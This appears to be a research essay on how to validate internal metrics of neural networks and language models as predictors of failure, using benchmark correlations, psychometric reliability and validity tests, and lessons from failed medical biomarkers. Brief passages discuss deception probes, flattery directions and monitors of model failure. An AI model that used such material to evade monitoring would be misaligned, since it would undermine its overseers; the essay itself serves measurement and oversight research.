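Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this common cause for safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted sum that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then correlated this sum with each safety benchmark. Its rank correlation with MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness that was then a common measure of alignment, was 0.79, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between capability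 benchmarks. They concluded that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Later studies found that the relation between capability and failure depends on the kind of failure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on a popular capability leaderboard. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised both scores, by 0.61 and 0.11. Among models from the same organization, the correlations in *Safety, or Just Capability?* varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Researchers therefore need to measure how capability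 relates to the particular failure they study.

As with question difficulty, if the failure is just a wrong answer, controlling for capability would remove the result. A better test is whether the metric predicts failure more accurately than an ordinary benchmark score, which is usually easier to get.

Other traits can stand in for a model's family. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.0002) between small models' vocabulary size and their average safety score. Models in a family often use the same vocabulary, so its size may simply indicate which company trained the model. An internal metric that depends on a family's architecture could produce a similar correlation.

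### A biomarker program for image classifiers

Chou and colleagues designed their study with medical biomarkers in mind. They argue that researchers can predict a network's failures without working out its mechanisms, just as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. Their program is to design metrics, find out which ones predict failure in medium-sized experiments, and apply those to models that people use.

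The experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. The architectures included versions of ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet. Each pairing of an architecture with one of two training algorithms had 48 networks, covering four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, between 88% and 95%.

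They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for pictures from categories it had never seen, mostly from a dataset called CIFAR-100. The accuracy of this classifier was the outcome. The metrics came only from the original ten categories. One of them, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions a class's cloud of activations occupies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's axes, it is

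(Σλ)² / Σλ²

A cloud with variances of 4, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 36 / 18 = 2. Effective dimension, a related measure, gives more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart.

The participation ratio, effective dimension and effective utility were strong predictors across architectures, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 was weak and inconsistent. Networks with lower effective dimension did worse on new categories. This is surprising at first because, in the theory behind the measure, lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks keep only what distinguishes the ten training categories and lose information needed for new ones. The relation applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy on the original task, since untrained networks also have high dimension but generalize badly.

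The three seeds for each setting are not independent. If networks with the same settings correlate at 0.9 on both measures, the 48 networks carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. A correlation of 0.8 would then have a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.92, instead of 0.67 to 0.88. The correlation would still be clearly positive, and repeating the analysis separately in several architectures adds support. The design also keeps general capability nearly constant. But learning rate and weight decay could affect both dimension and transfer, so the sweep doesn't show that low dimension causes the failures.

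The result didn't extend to another kind of failure. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, fog or other corruption, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. The pattern for the geometric measures changed with the type of corruption. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of failure to expect before choosing a metric.

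### Recounting the transfer test

In the final step, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures for which the PyTorch software library offers two sets of trained weights. The newer set, v2, is more accurate than v1 on ImageNet, the image dataset used to train them. They chose the set with higher effective dimension and utility, and made no choice unless both differences exceeded their margins of error. The outcome was again the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen activations, this time on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions.

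The published results list a verdict for 14 architectures, although the text mentions 15. The rule was right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%, and Chou and colleagues compare this with 37.22% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. The two percentages cover different sets of comparisons. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, so the figure for accuracy must include all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%, with one tie, so the geometric rule's advantage is larger than reported.

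However, accuracy is a weak baseline here because choosing by accuracy always selects v2. Always picking v1 requires no measurement and would be right in 85 of 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule also picked v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its advantage of seven comparisons over always picking v1 comes entirely from WideResNet, where it picked v2 and was right on eight of nine datasets.

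The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Each architecture appears nine times, and eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet. The table therefore counts the results by comparison, by architecture and by family. An architecture or family counts as correct if the geometric rule was right in more than half of its comparisons. The p-value compares the rule with coin tossing.

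| Unit of analysis | Geometric rule | Always v1 | p for geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture on one dataset | 92 of 126 | 85 of 126 | Below 0.000001 |
| Architecture | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 0.01 |
| Family | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.38 |

The rule made 58 correct predictions out of 72 for RegNet, but only 12 out of 27 for ViT (vision transformers). Unlike the other pairs, ViT's two sets of weights also differ in how much of the network was tuned. In v1, only the final classifier was tuned on ImageNet, whereas in v2 the whole network was.

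Comparing two sets of weights for the same architecture removes the influence of the architecture, but the differences between the sets can still be related across architectures. If PyTorch's developers changed the training of several architectures in similar ways, and those changes compressed the activations and harmed transfer, the results from the eight RegNets would mostly repeat one finding. Researchers need more cases like WideResNet, where the newer weights have the higher dimension, to separate the geometric rule from the alternative explanation that older weights transfer better.

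The geometric rule made no prediction for the other six architectures, which may also be informative. Accuracy predicted correctly in 27 (67 − 40) of the remaining 54 comparisons, so neither set of weights had a clear advantage there. The rule made predictions mostly where v1 had a clear advantage.

Chou and colleagues also tried other metrics and pairs of metrics, which were right 62% to 76% of the time. Some did slightly better than the main pair, so the test supports geometric measures in general more than it supports effective dimension and utility. The practical value also depends on how a developer uses the network. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on a new dataset instead of freezing them, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

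### What earlier sweeps found

Researchers had already run much larger sweeps to explain ordinary generalization, which is how well a network's accuracy on its training data carries over to new data of the same kind. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures. It also computed rank correlations while changing one training setting at a time, then averaged them, so that a measure couldn't succeed just by tracking one setting. Some measures of how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights predicted generalization well, while several based on the size of the weights predicted it poorly or had the wrong sign.

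Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging correlations across settings. A measure with a correlation of 0.8 in nine settings and −0.6 in a tenth would average 0.66, which looks good but is no use to someone working in the tenth. They looked at settings separately and found that measures with good averages could fail badly in some. They argued that a measure that explains generalization should hold in every setting. ViT's results raise the same concern about Chou and colleagues' overall figure of 73%.

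This standard is stricter than some uses require. A developer who works only with RegNets can use a metric that fails on ViT if someone has tested it on enough RegNets.

### Getting more from the models available

Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences between companies' data and methods. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, used such comparisons to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. At about 2.6 bits per weight, many small models could no longer define rare words. Across 23 compressed models, those with more parameters tended to keep more of their definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation between vocabulary size and definitions kept was only 0.12.

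Larger models could have done better because they came from better families. Singh and colleagues therefore compared the smallest and largest members of six families, each with its own fixed vocabulary. The larger model lost less in five families, and in the sixth the difference was under half a percentage point. Five out of six gives p = 0.22, so this check alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the overall correlation. Researchers could run the same test with an internal metric in place of parameter count, checking whether the family member with the higher value fails more often. With six independent families, they would need the same result in all six to reach p = 0.03.

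The same study shows that even a strong correlation across models may not support a decision. Across nine series of compressed models, the rise in perplexity on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions. Yet one model lost 43.6% of its definitions when its perplexity rose by 47.6%, while another lost only 3.6% when its perplexity rose by 44.7%. A developer could use perplexity to identify a ruined model, but not to set a limit that protects rare words.

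A multilevel model can combine the evidence within and between model families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses one to relate accuracy to model size, with a separate baseline and slope for each family. Researchers could replace size with an internal metric, but they would need many families to estimate how much the slopes vary.

Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that a baseline for each family ignores the structure inside it. A model and its instruction-tuned version, for example, are more closely related than two sizes of the same model. Choosing one member per family is simpler, but Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, object that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the rest independent. They recommend methods that use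 the whole family tree. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) applies one to languages, repeating the correlation over 1,000 plausible trees so that the result reflects uncertainty about how the languages are related. Model developers could record their models' family tree more exactly than linguists can reconstruct one for languages, though a model trained on the outputs of several others has no single parent.

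A leave-one-family-out test checks whether the relation between a metric and failure rates extends to new kinds of model. Researchers fit the relation on all the families except one, predict the failure rates in that family, and repeat until each has been left out. They should compare these predictions with ones based on capability alone. A test that splits models at random is much easier to pass, because versions of the same base model can end up in both the fitting and test sets. With five families there are only five real tests, so researchers should report each family's result as well as the average.

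Training many small models gives researchers more data and control. Each of the CIFAR-10 networks took one to three hours to train on a single graphics processor, so a set of 48 took 48 to 144 hours of processor time. The researchers chose the training settings, whereas people who compare public models often don't know them. But the results may not apply to larger models, which is why Chou and colleagues' test on PyTorch weights was necessary. Fine-tuning one language model many times is also feasible, but it can only show how the metric behaves in versions of that model.

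Checkpoints from one training run take almost no extra compute to produce, but they are poor substitutes for separate models. Failures usually become rarer during training, so any metric that also changes steadily will have a correlation near 1 or −1 with the failure rate. *Chinese Decision* (2026) plots several checkpoints from one run for each model size and warns that they are not replicates. It also notes that its confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training seeds. Researchers with several runs can compare them at the same step, which removes the shared trend. With a single run, they can at least check whether unusually large changes in the metric coincide with unusually large changes in the failure rate.

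Testing a metric within a single model avoids the shortage of data points, and repeating the test in models from separate families shows whether the method works more widely. If the metric's within-question AUROC is above 0.5 in all ten of ten independent families, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.002, even though ten models would be too few to detect most correlations across models. That result would support using the metric to monitor a model, but not to choose between models.

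## Tests of a measure taken from psychometrics

An internal metric can be noisy or measure something other than what its name suggests. Questionnaires for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, can have the same problems. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, offers tests for both. Tests of reliability check how consistent the scores are, and tests of validity check whether they measure what the researcher claims.

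### Reliability across prompts, seeds and layers

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average over many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance that isn't error:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Researchers can estimate a metric's reliability by measuring the same cases twice and correlating the results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes doing this with language models by either repeating the same prompt in separate runs or rewording it without changing its meaning. Both methods are useful for a metric read from responses. A metric read at the end of the prompt hardly changes between random seeds, so repeated runs would give a reliability near 1 even if a small change in wording altered every score.

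Agreement between layers is weaker evidence of a metric's reliability, because neighboring layers share most of the residual stream's content and therefore most of their errors. Comparing layers tests whether a result depends on the choice of layer, but it doesn't measure how noisy the metric is.

Reliability also depends on which cases the researcher compares. If true scores have a variance of 4 across questions and the error variance is 1, reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. Among responses to the same question, the true scores might have a variance of 0.25, and with the same error variance, reliability would be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A metric can therefore be reliable enough to rank questions but too noisy to rank the responses to one question.

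When the metric is a projection onto a direction, the direction itself can vary. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that directions computed from 5 to 30 samples varied so much that real differences between types of prompt disappeared. More data makes the directions more stable. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) computed a direction for each of six occupations 30 times, using 90 questions each time. At a temperature of 1.0, repeated versions of an occupation's direction had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of that agreement isn't specific to the occupation, because 36% to 84% of each direction's squared length lay along a component common to all six. The researchers therefore also compared every version with the average direction for each occupation, and every version was closest to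 the average for its own.

Averaging over several prompts raises reliability. If a single prompt has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k prompts:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If scores on any two prompts correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average over 16 prompts a reliability of (16 × 0.2) / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8. The formula assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, which may not be true of paraphrases in the same format. Suppose 20% of the variance is true, 20% is error common to all the paraphrases and 60% is error separate to each. Two paraphrases then correlate at 0.4, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for 16 of them. But averaging reduces only the separate error, so the true share of the variance in the average is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6/16), or 0.46.

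### Attenuation and its correction

Measurement error weakens correlations. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 when the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √0.40 = 0.63 with anything, even a perfectly measured outcome.

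Failure rates also have a reliability, which depends on the number of answers per question. If questions' true failure rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.3, rates based on 5 answers each have a reliability of 0.74, and rates based on 50 answers each have a reliability of 0.97. Graders add further error, which researchers often don't measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the share in the whole field may differ.

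Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) did this in *The reliability paradox* for two tests of how well people hold back a response, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They warned that the corrected figure is only an estimate and did not intend it for inference.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't make the evidence stronger. With 50 questions, an observed correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.55. Dividing by 0.65 widens the interval to 0.07 to 0.85, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. A developer's monitor also has to use the noisy metric, so its usefulness depends on the uncorrected correlation. If the metric and the grades share some error, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further.

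*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports the more basic objection that researchers who call the corrected figure the correlation between two underlying traits are assuming that the tests measure those traits. The correlation was supposed to help establish that.

### Error in the control variable

Noise in a control variable can create a false positive. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation was still significant 92% of the time after controlling for the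 ratings.

Question difficulty is a common control for internal metrics, and ratings of it are noisy. Suppose a metric and a failure rate each correlate with true difficulty at 0.7 and have no other connection, so they correlate with each other at 0.49. If the difficulty ratings have a reliability of 0.6, each correlates with the ratings at 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54. The partial correlation is then

(0.49 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.28

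The correct value is zero. A study of 100 questions would find this false effect significant about 80% of the time, and a study of 1,000 would almost always do so. More data makes the mistake more likely, because it reduces sampling error but not the error in the ratings.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate an underlying variable from several measures of it. The measures of difficulty could be human ratings, other models' failure rates and the number of steps in a solution. Researchers with only one measure can assume a range of reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, the partial correlation is 0.28 if they assume the ratings are perfectly reliable, 0.19 with a reliability of 0.8, and zero with the true reliability of 0.6.

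The same problem arises when researchers claim that two metrics detect different things because each improves a prediction that already includes the other. Two noisy measures of the same trait will often both be significant in such a test. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that this happens in more than 65% of studies with 300 cases, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 between the trait and the outcome.

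### The reliability paradox

An effect can appear in almost every experiment and still be a poor way to rank individuals. In the Stroop task, people name the color of a word's ink more slowly when the word names a different color. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. But when Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, the size of a student's slowdown had a reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. In a similar task with arrows, it was 0.40 and 0.57. A third effect, people's tendency to recognize a large letter faster than the small letters that form it, was highly robust but had an estimated reliability of zero.

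This happens because the two calculations treat differences between people in opposite ways. Reliability rises with those differences, because a ranking has to detect them. In a test of the average effect they are noise, so the test works best when everyone responds the same way.

A direction in activation space can have the same property. Suppose researchers add an instruction to flatter the user to 100 questions, and the projection on a "flattery" direction rises by 2.0 on average. The true rise varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The projection will rise on practically every question, since 2.0 is about nine times the standard deviation of the observed rises. But the size of the rise has a reliability of only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. If the true rise had a correlation of 0.5 with the failure rate, researchers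 would observe a correlation of about 0.22. The experiment shows that the direction responds to the instruction, but not that it can rank questions by how much flattery they provoke.

Subtracting a baseline often makes the ranking worse. If two scores have equal variances, the same reliability r, and a correlation of c, their difference has a reliability of (r − c) / (1 − c). For two projections with a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the difference is only 0.33.

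Redesigning a test can make its measurement of an effect more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* redesigned some of these tests so that people had to process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per task. Researchers could similarly choose prompts on which a metric varies widely. Better reliability also helps comparisons of groups, because poor reliability shrinks the differences between them, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out.

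### Convergent and discriminant validity

A reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. Convergent validity means different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means measures of different traits can be told apart. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both with a table of correlations called the multitrait–multimethod matrix.

In the made-up example below, researchers use two kinds of metric, a probe and a sparse autoencoder feature, to detect each of two kinds of failure, hallucination and capitulation. They calculate all four scores for the same responses. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

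| | Probe, hallucination | Probe, capitulation | Feature, hallucination | Feature, capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, hallucination | (0.85) | | | |
| Probe, capitulation | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Feature, hallucination | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| Feature, capitulation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria for reading such a table. The two measures of hallucination correlate at 0.45 and the two measures of capitulation at 0.40. Both correlations should be clearly above zero and higher than those between measures that differ in both failure and method (0.30 and 0.25), and they are. They should also be higher than the correlations between different failures measured by the same method (0.60 and 0.55), but they are lower.

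The two failures may really occur together, but that would also raise the correlations across methods, which are only about half as large. The rest probably comes from something each method measures regardless of the failure, such as response length. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses a simpler check that needs only one metric and tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a related one.

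Deception probes have had mixed results on a test of this kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 16 probes, each intended for one type of deception, on artificial examples of all 16 types. The intended probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance.

A high AUROC can't show that a score measures only one thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this with two scores. Let T be 1 if the target property is present and 0 if not, and let N be the same for an unrelated property. The first score is T and the second is T + 0.5N. The second score is at least 1 when the target is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, even though the second also changes with N.

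Klein then trained probes on data in which the target and an unwanted property matched 90% of the time, and edited texts to change only the unwanted property. In one test, the probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. Across 65 probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROCs, changing the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Training on data where gender and occupation were unrelated removed most of the effect.

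Researchers can also choose a better probe without editing any texts. When Klein picked the probe that did best on male nurses and female surgeons, the effect of gender fell from 22% of the gap to 13%, while AUROC fell by only 0.001. The method works only against unwanted properties that someone has identified and labeled.

### Incremental validity and criterion contamination

Incremental validity is how much a metric improves predictions that already use cheaper information. Researchers first predict failure from the model's confidence, the response length and a question-only baseline. They then add the metric and compare the two sets of predictions on new questions. With one existing predictor, the share of variance that both explain together is

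R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with failure and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose confidence correlates with failure at 0.5 and the metric at 0.4. Confidence alone explains 25% of the variance. If the two predictors correlate at 0.6, adding the metric raises this to 26.6%. If they correlate at only 0.1, it rises to 37.4%.

A metric that predicts well alone may therefore add little to a baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations added to information from the outputs on two tasks. In the first, correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, and the second used multiple-choice questions. Activations alone predicted errors better on the first task, but adding them to the baseline raised AUROC there by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama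 model, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on the second. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.983 on the first task. All four gains were statistically significant, but that is little evidence of whether they are large enough to justify the effort of reading the activations.

Sometimes the simpler measure is better. In all ten runs of one comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe did worse than a simple rule based on length.

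A metric that improves on noisy difficulty ratings only by measuring difficulty better is still useful to a developer who has no better ratings.

All these tests assume that the outcome is measured independently of the metric. Criterion contamination occurs when something other than real failure links the metric to the recorded outcome, as when a manager rates employees' work after seeing their test scores. A grader that marks down long answers contaminates the outcome in the same way for any metric that tracks length.

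In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to describe their own behavior, and had 151 people and three language models rate how they actually behaved. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but only in a single uncorrected test. The correlation with the language models' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting. The gap may reflect a bias that language-model graders share, in which case agreement among them wouldn't reveal it.

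### The Rasch model

A raw failure rate depends on both the model and the questions. Item response theory separates the two by giving each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The Rasch model is its simplest version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model with a fixed ability of 1 fails 27% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 73% of questions with a difficulty of 2.

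The odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If models A and B answer the same question, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ_A − θ_B), because b cancels. This ratio also equals the chance that only A is right divided by the chance that only B is right. If only A is right on 60 questions and only B is right on 20, the estimated difference in ability is ln(60/20), or about 1.1, however hard the questions were. When two questions are compared, the models' abilities cancel in the same way.

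To test an internal metric x, researchers can add it to the model:

log-odds of failure = bⱼ − θᵢ + γxᵢⱼ

Here γ measures what the metric adds once model i's ability and question j's difficulty are known. With a single model and a metric that has one value per question, researchers can't separate γ from difficulty. They need either several models or a metric that varies between responses to the same question.

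The Rasch model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. This assumption fails if one model's training data included a fact that another's did not. The difficulty estimates are also noisy. With 20 independent models and a success rate of 50%, the estimated difficulty b has a standard error of 0.45, so adjusting for it can leave some confounding.

### Measurement invariance

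Another problem with using several models is that a score may not mean the same thing in each of them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines measurement invariance as measuring the same trait in the same way across groups. The groups in a test of people might be speakers of different languages, while for internal metrics each model is a group with its own activation space.

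A direction found in one model has no meaning in another, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions, because training assigns the dimensions differently. Researchers can find a separate direction in each model, but the scales may differ. Suppose the metric equals 2 + t in model A and 5 + t in model B, where t is the risk of failure on some common scale. A score of 6 then means a risk of 4 in A but 1 in B. A one-point rise means the same increase in risk in both models, but if B's metric were 5 + 2t, it would mean half as large an increase in B as in A.

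Rescaling each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 doesn't solve this, and it also removes any real difference in average risk, which is what someone choosing between the models wants to know. A more useful check is to plot failure rate against the metric separately for each model, using the same questions and grading rule. If the curves differ, each model needs its own threshold.

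Even with the same method and data, scores from different models can mix the intended property with others in different proportions. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. When he chose probes by AUROC in the usual way, reversing the review's opinion of the food moved the service score by 69% of the gap between good and bad service in Qwen2.5-7B, but by 41% in Gemma-2-9B.

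Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scaled their role directions to each model's typical activation size before adding them to the activations. With deterministic decoding, a strength of 0.3 raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by 16.3 percentage points in Qwen, while a strength of 0.5 raised it by only 7.0 points in Llama. The Llama directions had passed the same tests of stability and separation between roles, so those tests don't show that equal strengths will have equal effects.

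Scores can also shift within a single model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. Most answered consistently when retested in the same language, but their profiles differed between languages.

### Models are not a population of people

Psychometric methods were developed for large samples of separate people, and it isn't clear what would count as such a sample of language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out two standard methods: Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a test's items agree, and factor analysis, which is used to look for traits behind groups of items. Using different personas as the sample would make the results depend on the choice of personas.

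Some evidence suggests that models differ in consistent ways. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared models' ratings of words on qualities such as morality, and found that a model's departures from the consensus on one quality were best predicted by its own departures on other qualities. However, related models can differ consistently and still not be independent.

Jung and colleagues also found that tests validated on people can fail on models. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the items were reworded, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer after the reversal to only 19% of the sexism items. Sexism and racism scores correlated positively, as theory predicts, but with only 17 models the correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval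 from about −0.01 to 0.78.

The scores didn't predict behavior. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to show more bias when recommending neighborhoods. This may be because direct questions about prejudice trigger safety training that ordinary tasks don't.

Questions written for humans can't be the whole explanation. Contreras wrote his questionnaire for language models, with items about habits such as unnecessary refusals. Its five scales had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was 0.09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low correlation.

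The objection about populations applies to tools that treat each model as a person. Factor analysis across models needs far more independent models than exist, and Rasch abilities are best read as a description of the models and questions in a study. Reliability, attenuation, discriminant validity and incremental validity don't have this limitation, because the sample can be questions or responses, and a researcher can collect thousands from one model. Testing invariance requires only the models being compared.

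The failure of questionnaires is less directly relevant, since an internal metric doesn't depend on a model's answers about itself. But the questionnaires passed tests of internal consistency or agreed with related tests and still didn't predict behavior, so an internal metric that passes the same tests still needs to be checked against failures that people have graded.

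## What failed medical biomarkers showed

Medical researchers have checked measurements against real outcomes for far longer than interpretability researchers have. A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure or protein levels, that indicates disease, risk or a response to treatment. Many promising biomarkers have failed, often for reasons that also apply to internal metrics.

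### Prognostic, predictive and surrogate markers

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), classifies biomarkers by their use. A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely an event is in patients who have a condition. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely to benefit from a treatment, or be harmed by it, than similar people without the biomarker. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint to judge a treatment in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Each type corresponds to a different claim about an internal metric.

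| Marker | Claim about an internal metric | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prognostic | Cases with a high value fail more often | Metric values and failures from the unaltered model |
| Predictive | A remedy, such as extra attempts, helps most where the value is high | Failure rates with and without the remedy, at high and low values |
| Surrogate | Changes to the model that lower the metric also lower the failure rate | Effects of several such changes on both |

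Suppose a model fails on 60% of questions with a high metric value and 20% of those with a low value. The metric is prognostic because it is associated with failure. If extra attempts reduce these rates to 30% and 20%, the metric is also predictive because it identifies the questions that benefit more, and a developer should use the extra attempts on those questions. If both rates instead fall by ten points, to 50% and 10%, the metric doesn't help the developer choose where to use the extra attempts. Gulati and Wunder tested a predictive claim by giving extra attempts to either risky or random questions. Most published correlations between internal metrics and failure support only a prognostic claim.

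The glossary also distinguishes clinical validation, which shows that a test identifies or predicts what it should, from clinical utility, which means that using the test improves health or provides useful information. Similarly, a monitor can predict model failures even if using it doesn't reduce them.

### A cancer test that detected sample handling

Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported a blood test for ovarian cancer that seemed almost perfect. They used a mass spectrometer to measure the intensity of proteins at about 15,200 mass-to-charge ratios. An algorithm searched samples from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, and found five ratios whose intensities together separated the groups. The team then tested this pattern on 116 new samples, which the operators processed without knowing the diagnoses. It correctly classified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage,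 and 63 of the 66 controls.

*Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) reanalyzed data from this experiment and two later ones by the same group. The original algorithm had put all 16 samples from women with benign disease in a category separate from both cancer and normal. But the spectra of those samples closely resembled spectra from the second experiment, which used a different type of chip to capture proteins. The laboratory had probably changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, and the algorithm had detected that change.

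In the third experiment, Baggerly and colleagues perfectly separated 162 cancer samples from 91 normal ones using only the intensities at ratios of 2.79 and 245.2. Both ratios are in a range where the instrument records mostly noise, and no biological difference could appear at 2.79, so the cancer and normal samples must have been processed differently. The five ratios from the second experiment failed to separate the samples in the third, even though both experiments used the same type of chip.

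Holding out samples doesn't protect against this error, because the difference in handling appears in both the training set and the test set. The finding of bias was disputed, and Baggerly, Coombes and Morris replied to a rebuttal in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007). The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reported in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) that OvaCheck, a planned commercial test based on this approach, did not advance to clinical use.

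Even an unbiased version might have been a poor screening test. Of the 116 samples, 43% came from women with cancer, and 50 of the 53 positive results were correct. If only 1 woman in 2,500 had cancer, fewer than 1% of the positive results from a test with the same error rates would be correct. A monitor that researchers test on equal numbers of failures and successes will look similarly precise, but most of its alarms will be false if failures are rare in use.

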